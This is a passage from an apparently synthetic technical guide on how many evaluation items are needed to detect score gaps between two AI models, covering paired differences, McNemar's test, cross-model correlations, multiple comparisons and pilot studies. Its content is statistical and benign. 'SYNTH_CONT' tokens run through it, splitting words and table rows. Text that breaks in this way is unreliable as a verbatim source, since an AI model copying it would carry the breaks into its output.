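The coding team also wants to know how small a difference between two models its 600 tasks can detect. Both models will attempt every task, so the team can subtract one model's score from the other's on each task and analyze the differences. Popoviciu's inequality also limits the variance of these differences, but to 1 instead of 1/4.

The sizes below are for independent items and one attempt per item by each model. The test is two-sided because either model might be better, and it has a total false-positive rate of 5% and 80% power.

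### The difference on a single item

Let D be model A's score on an item minus model B's. D is 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. Its average over the item population is the gap between the pass rates, δ = p_A − p_B. We call the better model A, so δ is positive.

D lies between −1 and 1, a range of 2, so the Popoviciu bound on its variance is 2²/4 = 1. The Bhatia–Davis bound, which also uses the gap δ, is (1 − δ)(δ + 1) = 1 − δ². For a small gap this is barely lower, for example 0.9991 when δ is 0.03.

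Unlike a pass/fail score, D has a middle value, and its variance depends on how often that value occurs. D² is 1 when exactly one model passes and 0 otherwise, so its average is the disagreement rate ψ. Subtracting the square of the mean gives

Var(D) = ψ − δ².

For the ten items in the first section, ψ was 0.3 and δ was 0.1, which gives the variance of 0.29 found there. The variance equals the Bhatia–Davis bound only when ψ = 1, which means A passes exactly the items B fails. I know of no reason to expect that from two real models, but the range of the scores allows it.

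### Sizes by assumption

The number of items follows from the same argument as for a threshold test, with a threshold of zero. If we use the same variance for both error rates, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(D)/δ².

The squared sum is about 7.85. An evaluator who only wants to estimate the gap to within a margin of error can replace it with 1.96² = 3.84, so a margin of 3 points takes about half as many items as a test for a 3-point gap. But if the margin is as wide as the true gap, the interval would include zero about half the time.

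A planner can lower the variance by assuming something about the cross-model correlation ρ_m. In terms of that correlation,

Var(D) = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ_m√[p_A(1 − p_A)p_B(1 − p_B)].

If ρ_m is zero or positive, the last term cannot increase the variance, so the variance is at most the sum of the two single-score variances. For a given gap δ, that sum is largest, at (1 − δ²)/2, when the pass rates are equally far above and below one half. The variance is smallest when A passes every item that B passes, plus some others. The disagreement rate then equals the gap, and the variance is δ(1 − δ).

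| Assumption | Var(D) | Items for a 3-point gap | Items for a 5-point gap | Smallest gap detectable with 600 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − δ² | 8,714 | 3,132 | 11.4 points |
| ρ_m is not negative | (1 − δ²)/2 | 4,357 | 1,566 | 8.1 points |
| The variance is 1/4 | 1/4 | 2,181 | 785 | 5.7 points |
| A passes everything B passes | δ(1 − δ) | 254 | 150 | 1.3 points |

The assumption in the second row is usually safe. Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even for unrelated models. I would use this row for planning when no results exist.

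The third row applies the bound for a single score to a comparison. At pass rates near one half, a variance of 1/4 requires a correlation of about 0.5, so the plan depends on that correlation, though the planner may not have noticed. If the correlation is zero, a test of 2,181 items has only a 51% chance of detecting the 3-point gap.

The last row is a mathematical minimum, and planners should not use it without evidence. The first and last rows describe the same gap, but the number of items they require differs by a factor of 34 because their disagreement rates differ.

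### Limits from the pass rates

A rough idea of the pass rates narrows the possible range of the disagreement rate ψ. If the two models' results are independent, ψ is p_A + p_B − 2p_A p_B. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) uses this value as the upper limit and the gap between the pass rates as the lower limit. If the results are negatively correlated, ψ can exceed that upper limit and reach as high as the smaller of p_A + p_B and 2 − p_A − p_B.

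The next table gives ψ for three pairs of pass rates 3 points apart, with the number of items needed in brackets. For every pair, the lowest possible ψ is 0.03, which requires 254 items.

| Pass rates | ψ if results are unrelated | Highest possible ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.515 and 0.485 | 0.50 (4,357) | 1 (8,714) |
| 0.70 and 0.67 | 0.43 (3,760) | 0.63 (5,487) |
| 0.93 and 0.90 | 0.16 (1,353) | 0.17 (1,475) |

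Two models that rarely fail can't get different results on many items, so the assumption about correlation hardly matters at high pass rates. If the average of the two pass rates is above 0.875 or below 0.125, ψ can't exceed 1/4, so 1/4 is an upper bound on the variance of the comparison whatever the correlation. Relying on this bound requires a forecast of both pass rates, which carries the risks described earlier for a single score.

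In an example from Stark and colleagues, two ways of scanning for pancreatic cancer are expected to find 81% and 90% of cases. If the disagreement rate ψ is as low as possible, 0.09, the study needs 74 patients with cancer for 90% power. If the results of the two scans are unrelated, ψ is 0.252 and the same formula gives 314 patients.

### McNemar's test

The standard test for paired pass/fail results is *McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Lin (2026) uses it in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* to compare ways of choosing which frames of a long video an AI model sees. On the same 200 questions, the model scored 53.5% with frames picked by a new method and 50.0% with evenly spaced frames. The two versions disagreed on 37 questions, so the pass rates imply that both passed 85 and both failed 78.

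| | Evenly spaced frames: pass | Evenly spaced frames: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New method: pass** | 85 | 22 | 107 |
| **New method: fail** | 15 | 78 | 93 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The 163 questions with the same result in both versions add nothing to the gap of 7 questions, which is 22 − 15. Call these two counts b and c. If the versions have equal pass rates, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either of them, like the toss of a fair coin. Each one adds 1 or −1 to b − c, so b − c has a mean of 0 and a variance of b + c. Dividing the difference by its standard deviation gives

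z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 7/√37 = 1.15.

That is below 1.96, so the difference is not significant. (Statisticians usually report the square, 1.32, and compare it with 1.96² = 3.84.) A fair coin tossed 37 times would give a split at least as uneven as 22 to 15 about 32% of the time. According to the documentation of the statistics program SAS, the test is equivalent to testing a single proportion against one half, with the disagreements as the sample.

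Lin calculates that 200 questions with this many disagreements give 80% power only for gaps of 8.5 points or more. On the full set of 900 questions, the new method's lead fell from 3.5 points to 1.2. The lead changed sign in 35.8% of the random 200-question subsets Lin drew from the full set.

The test ignores items on which the models agree, so removing the 85 questions that both versions pass would not change b, c or the verdict. But it would increase the gap from 3.5 to 6.1 points and make the correlation negative, about −0.19. The same can happen when a team builds an evaluation by discarding questions that its trial models all pass. If those models, or close relatives of them, are later compared on that evaluation, it is no longer safe to assume that ρ_m is not negative.

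### Connor's formula

R. J. Connor's formula of 1987 gives the number of items for McNemar's test. If the two pass rates are equal, δ is 0 and the variance of D is ψ. If the gap is δ, the variance is ψ − δ². As in the threshold test, the first variance goes with the multiplier for false positives and the second with the multiplier for power, which gives

n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²)]²/δ².

For Lin's 200 questions, ψ is 37/200 = 0.185 and the observed gap is 0.035. The numerator is (0.843 + 0.361)² = 1.449, and dividing by 0.035² gives 1,183. A new comparison of two versions that really differ by 3.5 points would therefore need nearly six times as many questions as Lin's. A planner who had no data and assumed only that the correlation is not negative would need about 3,200.

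The manual page for Stata's *power pairedproportions* applies the formula to a survey of 433 American men, of whom 54 switched from voting Republican in 2004 to Democratic in 2008 and 16 switched the other way. Detecting a shift of that size in a new survey takes 162 people. The simpler formula used in the tables above gives 157. The two formulas always differ by about five or six items, so the choice between them matters only for small tests.

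Power also rises with the correlation between a person's two votes. In Stata's example with 100 voters and a 10-point shift, power is 35% if the correlation is 0.2 and 87% if it is 0.8.

The choice of test matters slightly more than the choice between these formulas. The version above uses the bell curve, and the *exact conditional* version uses the binomial distribution of the coin tosses. In simulations with 500 items and a gap chosen to give 80% power, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found a median power of 79% for the bell-curve version and 76% for the exact one. A compromise called the *mid-p* version counts only half the probability of the observed split. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, it needs at most about three more pairs than the bell-curve version.

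Very low disagreement rates are the exception, because they leave few coin tosses to analyze. In the last row of the table of assumptions, 254 items produce about eight disagreements, all in A's favor. The bell-curve version needs only four disagreements in the same direction to find a difference, but four tosses of a fair coin all match 12.5% of the time, above the intended 5%. The exact version needs six. It has 78% power with 254 items and reaches 80% with 263.

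### Separate items for each model

Evaluators sometimes compare scores from different items, for example when two developers each report results on their own random subset of a benchmark. The variance of the difference is then the sum of the two scores' variances. In the worst case, detecting a 3-point gap takes 4,357 items for each model, or 8,714 items in total.

If both models take the same test and their results are uncorrelated, 4,357 items are enough in total. The models make as many attempts as they would on separate tests, but the evaluator writes half as many items. On a shared test, unlike on separate ones, any positive correlation between the models' results lowers the required number further.

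Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, used the worst case for separate samples to check their plan for measuring how much one reasoning step changes a model's chance of reaching the right answer. They had the model finish the problem repeatedly from just before the step and from just after it. One step changed the chance by about 5 percentage points on average. In the worst case, a pass rate of one half, detecting a change of that size takes about 1,600 attempts from each point, and they had planned for 16. They therefore trained their system on the accumulated change over many steps, which is larger and easier to detect.

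A reader who has only two published scores from the same test can't calculate ψ. Adding the two variances, as if the models had been tested on separate items, assumes a correlation of zero. If the correlation is actually positive, the resulting interval for the gap will be wider than necessary.

### Miller's 969 questions

Miller's sample-size formula separates the variance of the difference into differences between questions and noise in the answers:

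n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ².

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances of passing. σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' within-item variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts each model makes at each question. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and both within-item variances are zero. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes 969 questions, so Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

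The value of 1/9 is a mistake. Miller assumes that each model's chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's variance is then 1/12, and the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. A variance of 1/9 would require a correlation of 1/3. Under Miller's assumptions, the example needs 727 questions.

The example also doesn't describe pass/fail scores, which is a more serious problem for planners. It assumes the evaluator can observe each model's exact chance of answering correctly, as on some multiple-choice tests. With one pass/fail attempt per question, each model adds a within-item variance of 1/6.

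| | Miller's ω² = 1/9 | Corrected ω² = 1/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance with exact chances | 1/9 | 1/12 |
| Questions for a 3-point gap | 969 | 727 |
| Variance with one pass/fail attempt | 4/9 | 5/12 |
| Questions for a 3-point gap | 3,876 | 3,634 |

Using single attempts instead of exact chances of passing multiplies the number of questions needed by four or five, bringing it close to the 4,357 needed when the correlation is zero. This is because the correlation of 0.5 is between the models' chances of passing, not their scores. Answer noise leaves the covariance at 1/24 but raises the variance of each model's scores from 1/12 to 1/4, so the correlation between the scores, ρ_m, is only (1/24)/(1/4) = 1/6. With one attempt at each of 1,000 such questions, an evaluator can detect gaps of about 5.7 points rather than 3.

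Repeated attempts reduce the number of questions needed. With four attempts per question by each model, the corrected variance is 1/12 + (1/3)/4 = 1/6, and the test needs 1,454 questions. With ten attempts it needs 1,018. Unlimited repeats would reduce the variance of the comparison to a fifth of its one-attempt value, but the variance of a single model's score only to a third, because the shared questions already cancel part of the between-item variance in the comparison. As with a single score, repeats don't lower the worst-case variance, so the bound of (1 − δ²)/2 applies for any number of attempts.

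### Correlations hidden in a calculation

In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested whether an added safety layer makes AI models respond properly when a simulated patient's conversation shows a risk of harm. Without pilot data, they used an approach they described as conservative and calculated that McNemar's test would require at least 197 such conversations per model.

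The target was a *Cohen's h* of 0.20. This measure compares two proportions on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 1. Near one half, a value of 0.20 means a gap of about 10 percentage points. Dividing 7.85 by 0.20² gives 197, the number of conversations needed to compare one sample with a fixed proportion. Comparing two uncorrelated sets of results doubles the variance, so it takes 393 conversations. If the results have a correlation of ρ_m, the number is roughly 393 × (1 − ρ_m), so 197 is enough only if the correlation is at least about 0.5.

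This is inferred from the arithmetic, because Areias and colleagues state neither a correlation nor a disagreement rate. They called the plan conservative because they had merged four categories of response into two, but that merging doesn't address how strongly the paired results are correlated. The low number probably did no harm here, because the safety layer raised the estimated rate of proper responses by 26 points for one model and 59 for the other. With the same number, a study looking for a 10-point gap could have missed it.

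*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* describes a related mistake, which is to leave out the second model's variance. Suppose two models have pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30. The variance of the difference is 0.327, and a test needs 1,028 items. A planner who takes the one-sample size for the same gap, 736, and multiplies it by 1 − 0.30 to allow for the pairing gets 515, about half the correct number. For small gaps, this shortcut always halves the size.

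Some correlations are also impossible. If one model passes 95% of items and the other 50%, ρ_m can't exceed 0.23, even if the better model passes every item the other passes. Entering a correlation of 0.5 would give a variance below the minimum of δ(1 − δ). Planning with ψ makes such errors easier to notice, because its limits follow directly from the pass rates.

Assuming only that the cross-model correlation is not negative, the coding team can detect a gap of 8.1 points with 600 independent tasks. Family effects could make the smallest detectable gap larger. The team could detect a 3-point gap with the same tasks only if the models disagreed on no more than about 7% of them. At pass rates near one half, that requires a cross-model correlation of about 0.86.

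## How strongly models' results are correlated in practice

A cross-model correlation of 0.86 is unusually high for models from different developers. Published values for models with similar scores are often near 0.5. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 instead of zero would halve the number of items a new test needs. Planners without pilot data can use a published value, but their test or models may differ from those that produced it.

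### A typical value of one half

Wang gathered question-level results from many evaluations and calculated the variance of the difference for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, this variance was close to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate of one of the two models. If two models have the same pass rate p, the variance of their difference is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ_m), so Wang's result implies a correlation ρ_m of about 0.5.

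A simple statistical model explains the number. Suppose both models have the same chance u of passing a given item and answer independently. The variance of their difference on that item is 2u(1 − u). Wang assumes that u follows a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which puts most items near 0 or near 1. The average of 2u(1 − u) is then exactly p(1 − p), which corresponds to a correlation of one half. If u were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation would be 1/3. A value of one half therefore depends on tests having many items that similar models nearly always pass or nearly always fail.

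Wang plotted only pairs of models whose scores were less than five standard errors apart. This selection suits a planner who wants to detect a small gap, but it provides little evidence about models of very different ability. The rule also fails on multiple-choice tests when models do little better than guessing, because two models' guesses are unrelated. With four options and a pass rate of 0.25, the variance is then about 0.375 instead of 0.19, so a comparison needs twice as many items. A new multiple-choice test that is too hard for current models is likely to have this problem.

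Wang also measured the noise from the choice of questions separately from the noise in the models' answers. On MATH-500, with about 1,000 answers to each question from each model, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half the standard error due to the answers. Answer noise therefore typically made up at least four fifths of the variance, and averaging enough attempts per question could cut the required number of questions to a fifth or less. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the scores of two typical models must differ by about 8 points to be significantly different with one attempt per problem, but only by 2 to 4 points when many attempts are averaged.

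The exceptions are mostly at low temperatures. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but their total was about the same. A planner can therefore predict the variance of a one-attempt comparison more reliably than the benefit of repeated attempts.

Randomness in models' answers also limits how high the correlation can be. In the ClawsBench pilot, the correlation between repeated attempts by the same model was 0.48. The correlation between two different models' results can't exceed the geometric mean of their repeat correlations. A team that tests similarly erratic agents with one attempt per task can therefore expect a cross-model correlation of at most about one half, however alike the agents are.

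### How much the correlation varies

Correlations that average one half can still differ widely between pairs of models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala compared five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests, with ten pairs per test and 40 in total. For each pair, Kotawala calculated how many items it would take to detect the observed gap if both models answered the same items, and how many if each answered separate items. Using the same items reduced the number by a median factor of 2.15. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 across all pairs, and from 1.60 to 2.75 for the middle half.

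When pass rates are equal, this factor is 1/(1 − ρ_m), so the median corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53, close to Wang's value, and the extremes correspond to about 0.25 and 0.81.

Kotawala wrongly describes the unpaired calculation as Miller's formula. Miller explicitly assumes that both models answer the same questions, and subtracts the covariance between their scores. The factor of 2.15 therefore measures the gain from using shared questions, not an improvement on Miller's method.

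The correlation depends on the test as well as the models. Kotawala's data include results for Google's Gemma-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B on three multiple-choice tests where their scores were less than 2 points apart.

| Test | Questions | Disagreement rate | ρ_m | Items for a 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 15.2% | 0.68 | about 1,320 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 5.4% | 0.81 | about 460 |
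| Winogrande | 1,267 | 14.1% | 0.59 | about 1,220 |

A planner who used the disagreement rate from HellaSwag to size ARC-Challenge would write about a third of the items needed, even when comparing the same two models.

Kotawala also examined the ten highest-scoring models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. The correlation between neighbors in the ranking ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. The most correlated pair, CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b, whose names suggest a common origin, got different results on only 52 questions. Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, with a correlation of 0.45, got different results on 3,134.

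For each pair of neighbors, Kotawala checked whether the test had enough questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The test had too few for four of the nine pairs if the questions were independent, and too few for six when Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as families.

For example, the fourth- and fifth-ranked models differed by 6.6 points, a gap that would take only 433 independent questions to detect. But much of the gap came from particular subjects. Although the correlation of the item-by-item differences within a subject was only 0.036, there were about 859 questions per subject, so the design effect was 31.5 and the required number of questions rose to 13,621. A cross-model correlation does not include this effect, so a planner who borrows one still has to allow for question families.

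The count of six depends on how the questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in half gave five, and grouping questions by difficulty gave nine. The difficulty groups came from the same models' results, however, so a planner could not have fixed them in advance. As with MMLU, treating subjects as families makes sense only if the evaluator wants to generalize to other subjects.

### Compressed models and other close relatives

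The largest published set of disagreement rates comes from pairs of nearly identical models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. All the compressed models are *quantized*, meaning they store the original's numerical weights with fewer bits. Each comparison covers one pair of models on one task, and there are fewer than 60 pairs. MMLU supplies 1,311 of the comparisons because each of its subjects counts as a separate task.

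The median disagreement rate was 0.12, and the middle half of the rates ran from 0.064 to 0.225. At pass rates near one half, 0.12 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76. The compressed model had the same score as its original in 145 comparisons, but the two still disagreed on some items in 128 of those.

Singh used these rates to plan *equivalence tests*. Such a test starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least a chosen margin. With a margin of 2 points, the evaluator declares them equivalent only if a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within 2 points of zero. For two models that are truly equal, Singh's formula is

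n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × ψ/0.02².

With ψ = 0.12, the formula gives 1,855 items. It would give 7,722 if the evaluator treated the two sets of results as independent.

Both figures are too low for the 80% power that Singh states. The interval has to stay inside the margin on both sides, which at either sample size happens only if the observed gap is within 0.84 standard errors of zero. Equal models have a 60% chance of meeting that condition. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives 80% power and raises the sizes to about 2,570 and 10,700, leaving the ratio between them at 4.2.

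These rates would be a poor guide for comparing models from two developers. A compressed model has the same training as its original and nearly the same weights, so it tends to pass and fail the same items. Separately trained models may have learned from different data and have different weaknesses. Suppose a planner assumes a disagreement rate of 0.12 and writes 1,039 items to detect a 3-point gap. If the models have pass rates near one half and a correlation of 0.5, the true disagreement rate is 0.25, and the test has only 49% power.

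Singh warns against applying the figures to other tests or compression methods. The rates vary even among compressed models, with a median of 0.048 for comparisons from one vendor's newer releases and 0.137 for older models that volunteers had compressed. In a separate experiment, Singh compressed each of four small models by two methods, and the two versions of each model disagreed on 11% to 29% of the items.

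A low disagreement rate can also come from high pass rates instead of similar models. *PolyRoute* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) tested systems that sort customers' messages by department. The top five fine-tuned systems, all trained from the same multilingual model, disagreed on an average of 3.6% of messages. But they passed about 95% of messages, and systems with that pass rate and uncorrelated results would disagree on only about 9.5%. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.62, not much above Wang's typical value. Using the 3.6% rate for a test with pass rates near one half would therefore seriously underestimate disagreement.

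### Choosing a value without a pilot

The table shows what the published values would mean for a new test with pass rates near one half, one attempt per item and independent items.

| Basis for the plan | ρ_m | Items for a 3-point gap | Smallest gap detectable with 600 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation is not negative | 0 | 4,357 | 8.1 points |
| Lowest of Kotawala's 40 pairs | 0.25 | about 3,270 | 7.0 points |
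| Wang's typical value | 0.5 | 2,181 | 5.7 points |
| Singh's median for compressed models | 0.76 | 1,039 | 3.9 points |

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable forecast for two models with similar scores on a test like the ones Wang studied, but many pairs fall below this typical value. A planner who uses 0.5 when the true correlation is 0.25 gets 63% power instead of 80%.

When missing a difference would have serious consequences and nobody can add items later, the first row is the safer choice. The second row is a compromise, but it comes from only five small models, and a new pair could have a lower correlation. The last row suits only a team that plans to compare compressed models with their originals. Using any of the last three rows replaces the worst-case bound with an assumption about the models, so the team should state in its plan which correlation it uses and where the value came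 from.

### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Some studies measure a different kind of similarity that planners could mistake for ρ_m. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. For 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with a third if models chose at random among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

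Neither figure is a pass/fail correlation, because two models that both get a question wrong both score 0, whichever options they choose. Two models could fail exactly the same questions but always choose different wrong options, which would give a pass/fail correlation of 1 and an agreement on wrong answers of 0%. They could also fail unrelated sets of questions but choose the same wrong option whenever both fail, which would give a correlation of 0 and an agreement of 100%. An agreement of 60% therefore can't go into a sample-size formula as ρ_m = 0.6.

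The study is still useful for judging which models are related. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. But models from different developers aren't necessarily independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

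Agreement on wrong answers matters more directly when one model grades another. A grader that makes the same mistakes as the model it grades will mark some wrong answers as passes, and adding more items won't correct that.

### When the correlation may be negative

The correlations above are all positive, which supports Miller's expectation, but they come from general-purpose models, or versions of them, on broad tests. Two models' results could be negatively correlated if the items that are hard for one are easy for the other.

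Two models' results can be negatively correlated if the models have different specialties. Suppose half of a coding test is in Python and half in Rust. Model A passes 90% of the Python tasks and 30% of the Rust tasks, and model B does the reverse, so both pass 60% overall. If their results are unrelated within each half, the correlation over the whole test is about −0.38 and the disagreement rate is 0.66. Detecting a 3-point gap would then take about 5,750 items, more than the 4,357 in the first row of the table. The highest possible correlation is −0.25, which occurs when the stronger model in each half passes every task the weaker one passes.

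Refusals can have a similar effect on tests for dangerous capabilities, where evaluators often score a refusal as a fail. If a model refuses at random, its correlation with other models moves towards zero but doesn't become negative. A negative correlation is more likely if the model refuses the most explicit questions and those are also the easiest, because it then fails the questions that a model with fewer refusals passes most often. If both models refuse the same questions, the refusals make their results more alike.

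Deleting the items that both models pass can also make the correlation negative, as with Lin's video questions. If two models each pass 70% of a draft test, their results have a correlation of 0.5, and they give the same answers when retested, deleting those items leaves a correlation of −0.35. The variance of the difference between their pass rates is then 35% higher than it would be if their results were uncorrelated and their pass rates on the remaining items were the same.

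If a test keeps only the items that one model failed, and that model gives the same answers again, it fails every item, so its scores have no variance and cannot correlate with another model's. The comparison is unfair to that model, however many items the test has. A test built partly from model A's failures and partly from model B's has the same structure as the Python and Rust example, so the two models' results are likely to be negatively correlated.

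A planner who suspects any of this can use the bound that holds for any correlation, which requires 8,714 items for a 3-point gap. For specialized models, it may be more useful to report results for each kind of task separately, because an overall gap near zero would not show that each model is much better at half of the test.

### Many models on one test

Evaluators often run many models on the same items, so a sample that happens to be easy raises all the scores. With 600 independent items, pass rates of one half and a correlation of 0.5 between every two models, each score has a standard error of 2.0 points. Half of that variance is common to all the models, so averaging the scores of ten models lowers the standard error only to 1.5 points, and adding more models cannot lower it below 1.4.

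The error that models share on a test cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from another, but it remains in a threshold test. Suppose ten models each have a pass rate exactly at a safety limit, and a test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing each one. If they take separate tests, the chance of clearing at least one is 40%. If they all take the same test and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls to about 25%, but when the test wrongly clears any model, it clears two on average. Several scores below the limit on the same test are therefore weaker evidence than the same number from separate tests.

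Correlations also make it hard to give each model on a leaderboard a single error bar. Wang describes a case with two very similar models and a third that is unlike either. The gap between the similar models is much less uncertain than the gap between one of them and the third, so no single error bar for either of the similar models suits both comparisons.

Testing many pairs increases the chance of at least one false positive. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, 45 tests at the 5% level would produce 2.25 false positives on average. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so the difference within each pair must be significant at 0.05/45, or about 0.1%. The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the 45 separate chances, so it is at most 5% however the results are correlated. A planner can therefore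 use the correction without knowing any of the correlations.

The price in items is moderate. The next table assumes only that cross-model correlations are not negative, and gives each planned comparison 80% power.

| Planned comparisons | Number of tests | Items for a 3-point gap | Smallest gap detectable with 600 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 1 | 4,357 | 8.1 points |
| Three models, all pairs | 3 | about 5,810 | 9.3 points |
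| Ten models, one against each of the others | 9 | about 7,250 | 10.4 points |
| Ten models, all pairs | 45 | about 9,340 | 11.8 points |

Going from one comparison to 45 slightly more than doubles the required number of items. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a new model beats nine older ones can plan for nine tests if they list those tests before anyone sees the results.

In published results, correcting for multiple comparisons changes some conclusions but not most. Khan and Kumar K S compared 13 systems on 322 messages, which gives 78 pairs. At a 1% significance threshold for each pair, 55 pairs differed significantly, and 48 still did after the Bonferroni correction. Among Kotawala's 40 pairs of small models, correction raised the number with too few items to detect the observed gap from 11 to 14.

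The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the tests are positively correlated. *Holm's method* is somewhat less strict and also works under any correlation. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next smallest with 0.05/44, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the models are equally good.) Holm's method always finds at least as many differences as the Bonferroni correction, so a team can size its test for Bonferroni and analyze the results with Holm.

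Both methods allow for any correlation between the tests, but they require each test to be valid by itself. If the coding team treats all 600 tasks as independent even though some share a codebase, its p-values may be too small, and dividing 0.05 by the number of comparisons won't reliably correct that.

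## Revising the size once results arrive

An evaluator who wants a new test to detect a 3-point gap between two models needs 4,357 items if they assume only that the models' results are not negatively correlated. The evaluator can budget for that many as a maximum, write and run a first batch, and stop early if the results show that fewer will do. Each batch has to be a random selection of the items the evaluator would eventually write, because early results are a poor guide to the rest if the easy items come first.

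### What a small pilot can tell

Suppose two models attempt 20 pilot items and disagree on four, a disagreement rate ψ of 0.2. The formula for comparisons gives about 1,740 items. But a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for ψ runs from 0.057 to 0.437, which would require about 490 items at the low end and about 3,800 at the high end.

| Pilot items | Disagreements | 95% interval for ψ | Items for a 3-point gap, at the observed rate | Items at the upper limit |
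|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.057 to 0.437 | 1,740 | 3,800 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.100 to 0.337 | 1,740 | 2,930 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 to 0.168 | – | 1,460 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 to 0.071 | – | 610 |

Planning with the observed disagreement rate often makes the test too small. If the true ψ is 0.25, the test needs about 2,170 items. A 20-item pilot has a 23% chance of showing three or fewer disagreements. The evaluator would then write at most 1,300 items, and the test would have at most 58% power. With a 50-item pilot, the chance of observing a rate of 15% or lower is 4.5%.

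Planning with the upper limit makes the test too small after at most 2.5% of pilots, but a 20-item pilot then rarely reduces the size much. In the first row, it lowers the ceiling of 4,357 by only 13%.

The same is true for a single model's score. If a model passes 18 of 20 pilot items, the observed pass rate of 0.9 gives an estimated variance of 0.09, and a margin of 3 points would require 385 items. But the interval for the pass rate extends down to 0.68, where the variance is 0.217 and the same margin requires about 925 items, not far below the worst case of 1,068. A larger pilot with the same pass rate, 45 of 50, lowers the requirement to about 730. If the interval includes 0.5, where the variance is largest, the requirement stays at the worst case.

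The evaluator should keep planning for the smallest gap that would matter, not the gap observed in a pilot. With ψ = 0.25, the gap observed on 50 items has a standard error of 7 points, which is too large to distinguish a true gap of 3 points from none.

A 50-task pilot gives the best estimate of ψ when each task comes from a different codebase, but that design gives no information about the within-family correlation. Estimating the correlation requires at least two tasks from the same codebase, so two tasks from each of 25 codebases may be the better choice.

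### When the pilot shows no variance

If two models agree on every pilot item, the observed variance of the difference is zero, and the usual formulas suggest that no more items are needed. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, met this problem when they compared a language model with updated versions of itself. They drew repeated pairs of responses to each prompt and had another model score them from 1 to 10. In an early version of the experiment, some configurations of a small model called SmolLM2 had no observed variance on 30–49% of prompts, because every sampled pair agreed. (The later, complete experiments replaced these results.)

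Zhang and colleagues warn that the true variance may still be positive, and that a test planned from such estimates can look more precise than it is. The ordinary interval and the bootstrap both shrink to zero width on data like these. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit does not. After n agreements and no disagreements, it is

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For 64 pairs the limit is 5.6%. Two scores between 1 and 10 can differ by up to 9 points, so the average difference on that prompt could still be as large as 0.5 points. Lowering that bound to 0.05 points would take 663 agreements in a row.

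### Stein's two-stage method

A pilot is cheaper if its items also count towards the final result. In 1945 the statistician Charles Stein showed how to do this with a guarantee. The evaluator runs n₁ items, calculates their variance s² with divisor n₁ − 1, and sets the total at

n = t² × s²/margin².

Here t is slightly larger than 1.96 and comes from Student's t distribution with n₁ − 1 degrees of freedom. The evaluator then runs the remaining items and averages all the scores, but keeps s² from the first stage. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average is within the margin of the true mean at least 95% of the time, whatever the variance. This works because knowing the variance of a bell-curve sample doesn't help predict whether its average is too high or too low. The larger multiplier increases the number of items required by 14% after a first stage of 20 items and by 5% after one of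 50.

Pass/fail scores don't meet the condition, because the share of passes determines their variance. A model with a pass rate of 95% has a 36% chance of passing all the first 20 items. If it does, s² is zero and the method stops with an estimated pass rate of 100%. Stein's guarantee is therefore only approximate for pass/fail tests, and the first stage needs to be large enough to include both passes and fails.

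Suppose the coding team wants a margin of 4 points, which takes 601 independent tasks in the worst case. If a model passes 80 of the first 100, Stein's formula gives a total of 398 tasks. A more cautious team would use the lower end of the interval for the pass rate, 0.71, and run about 500 tasks.

### Updating the disagreement rate without seeing who leads

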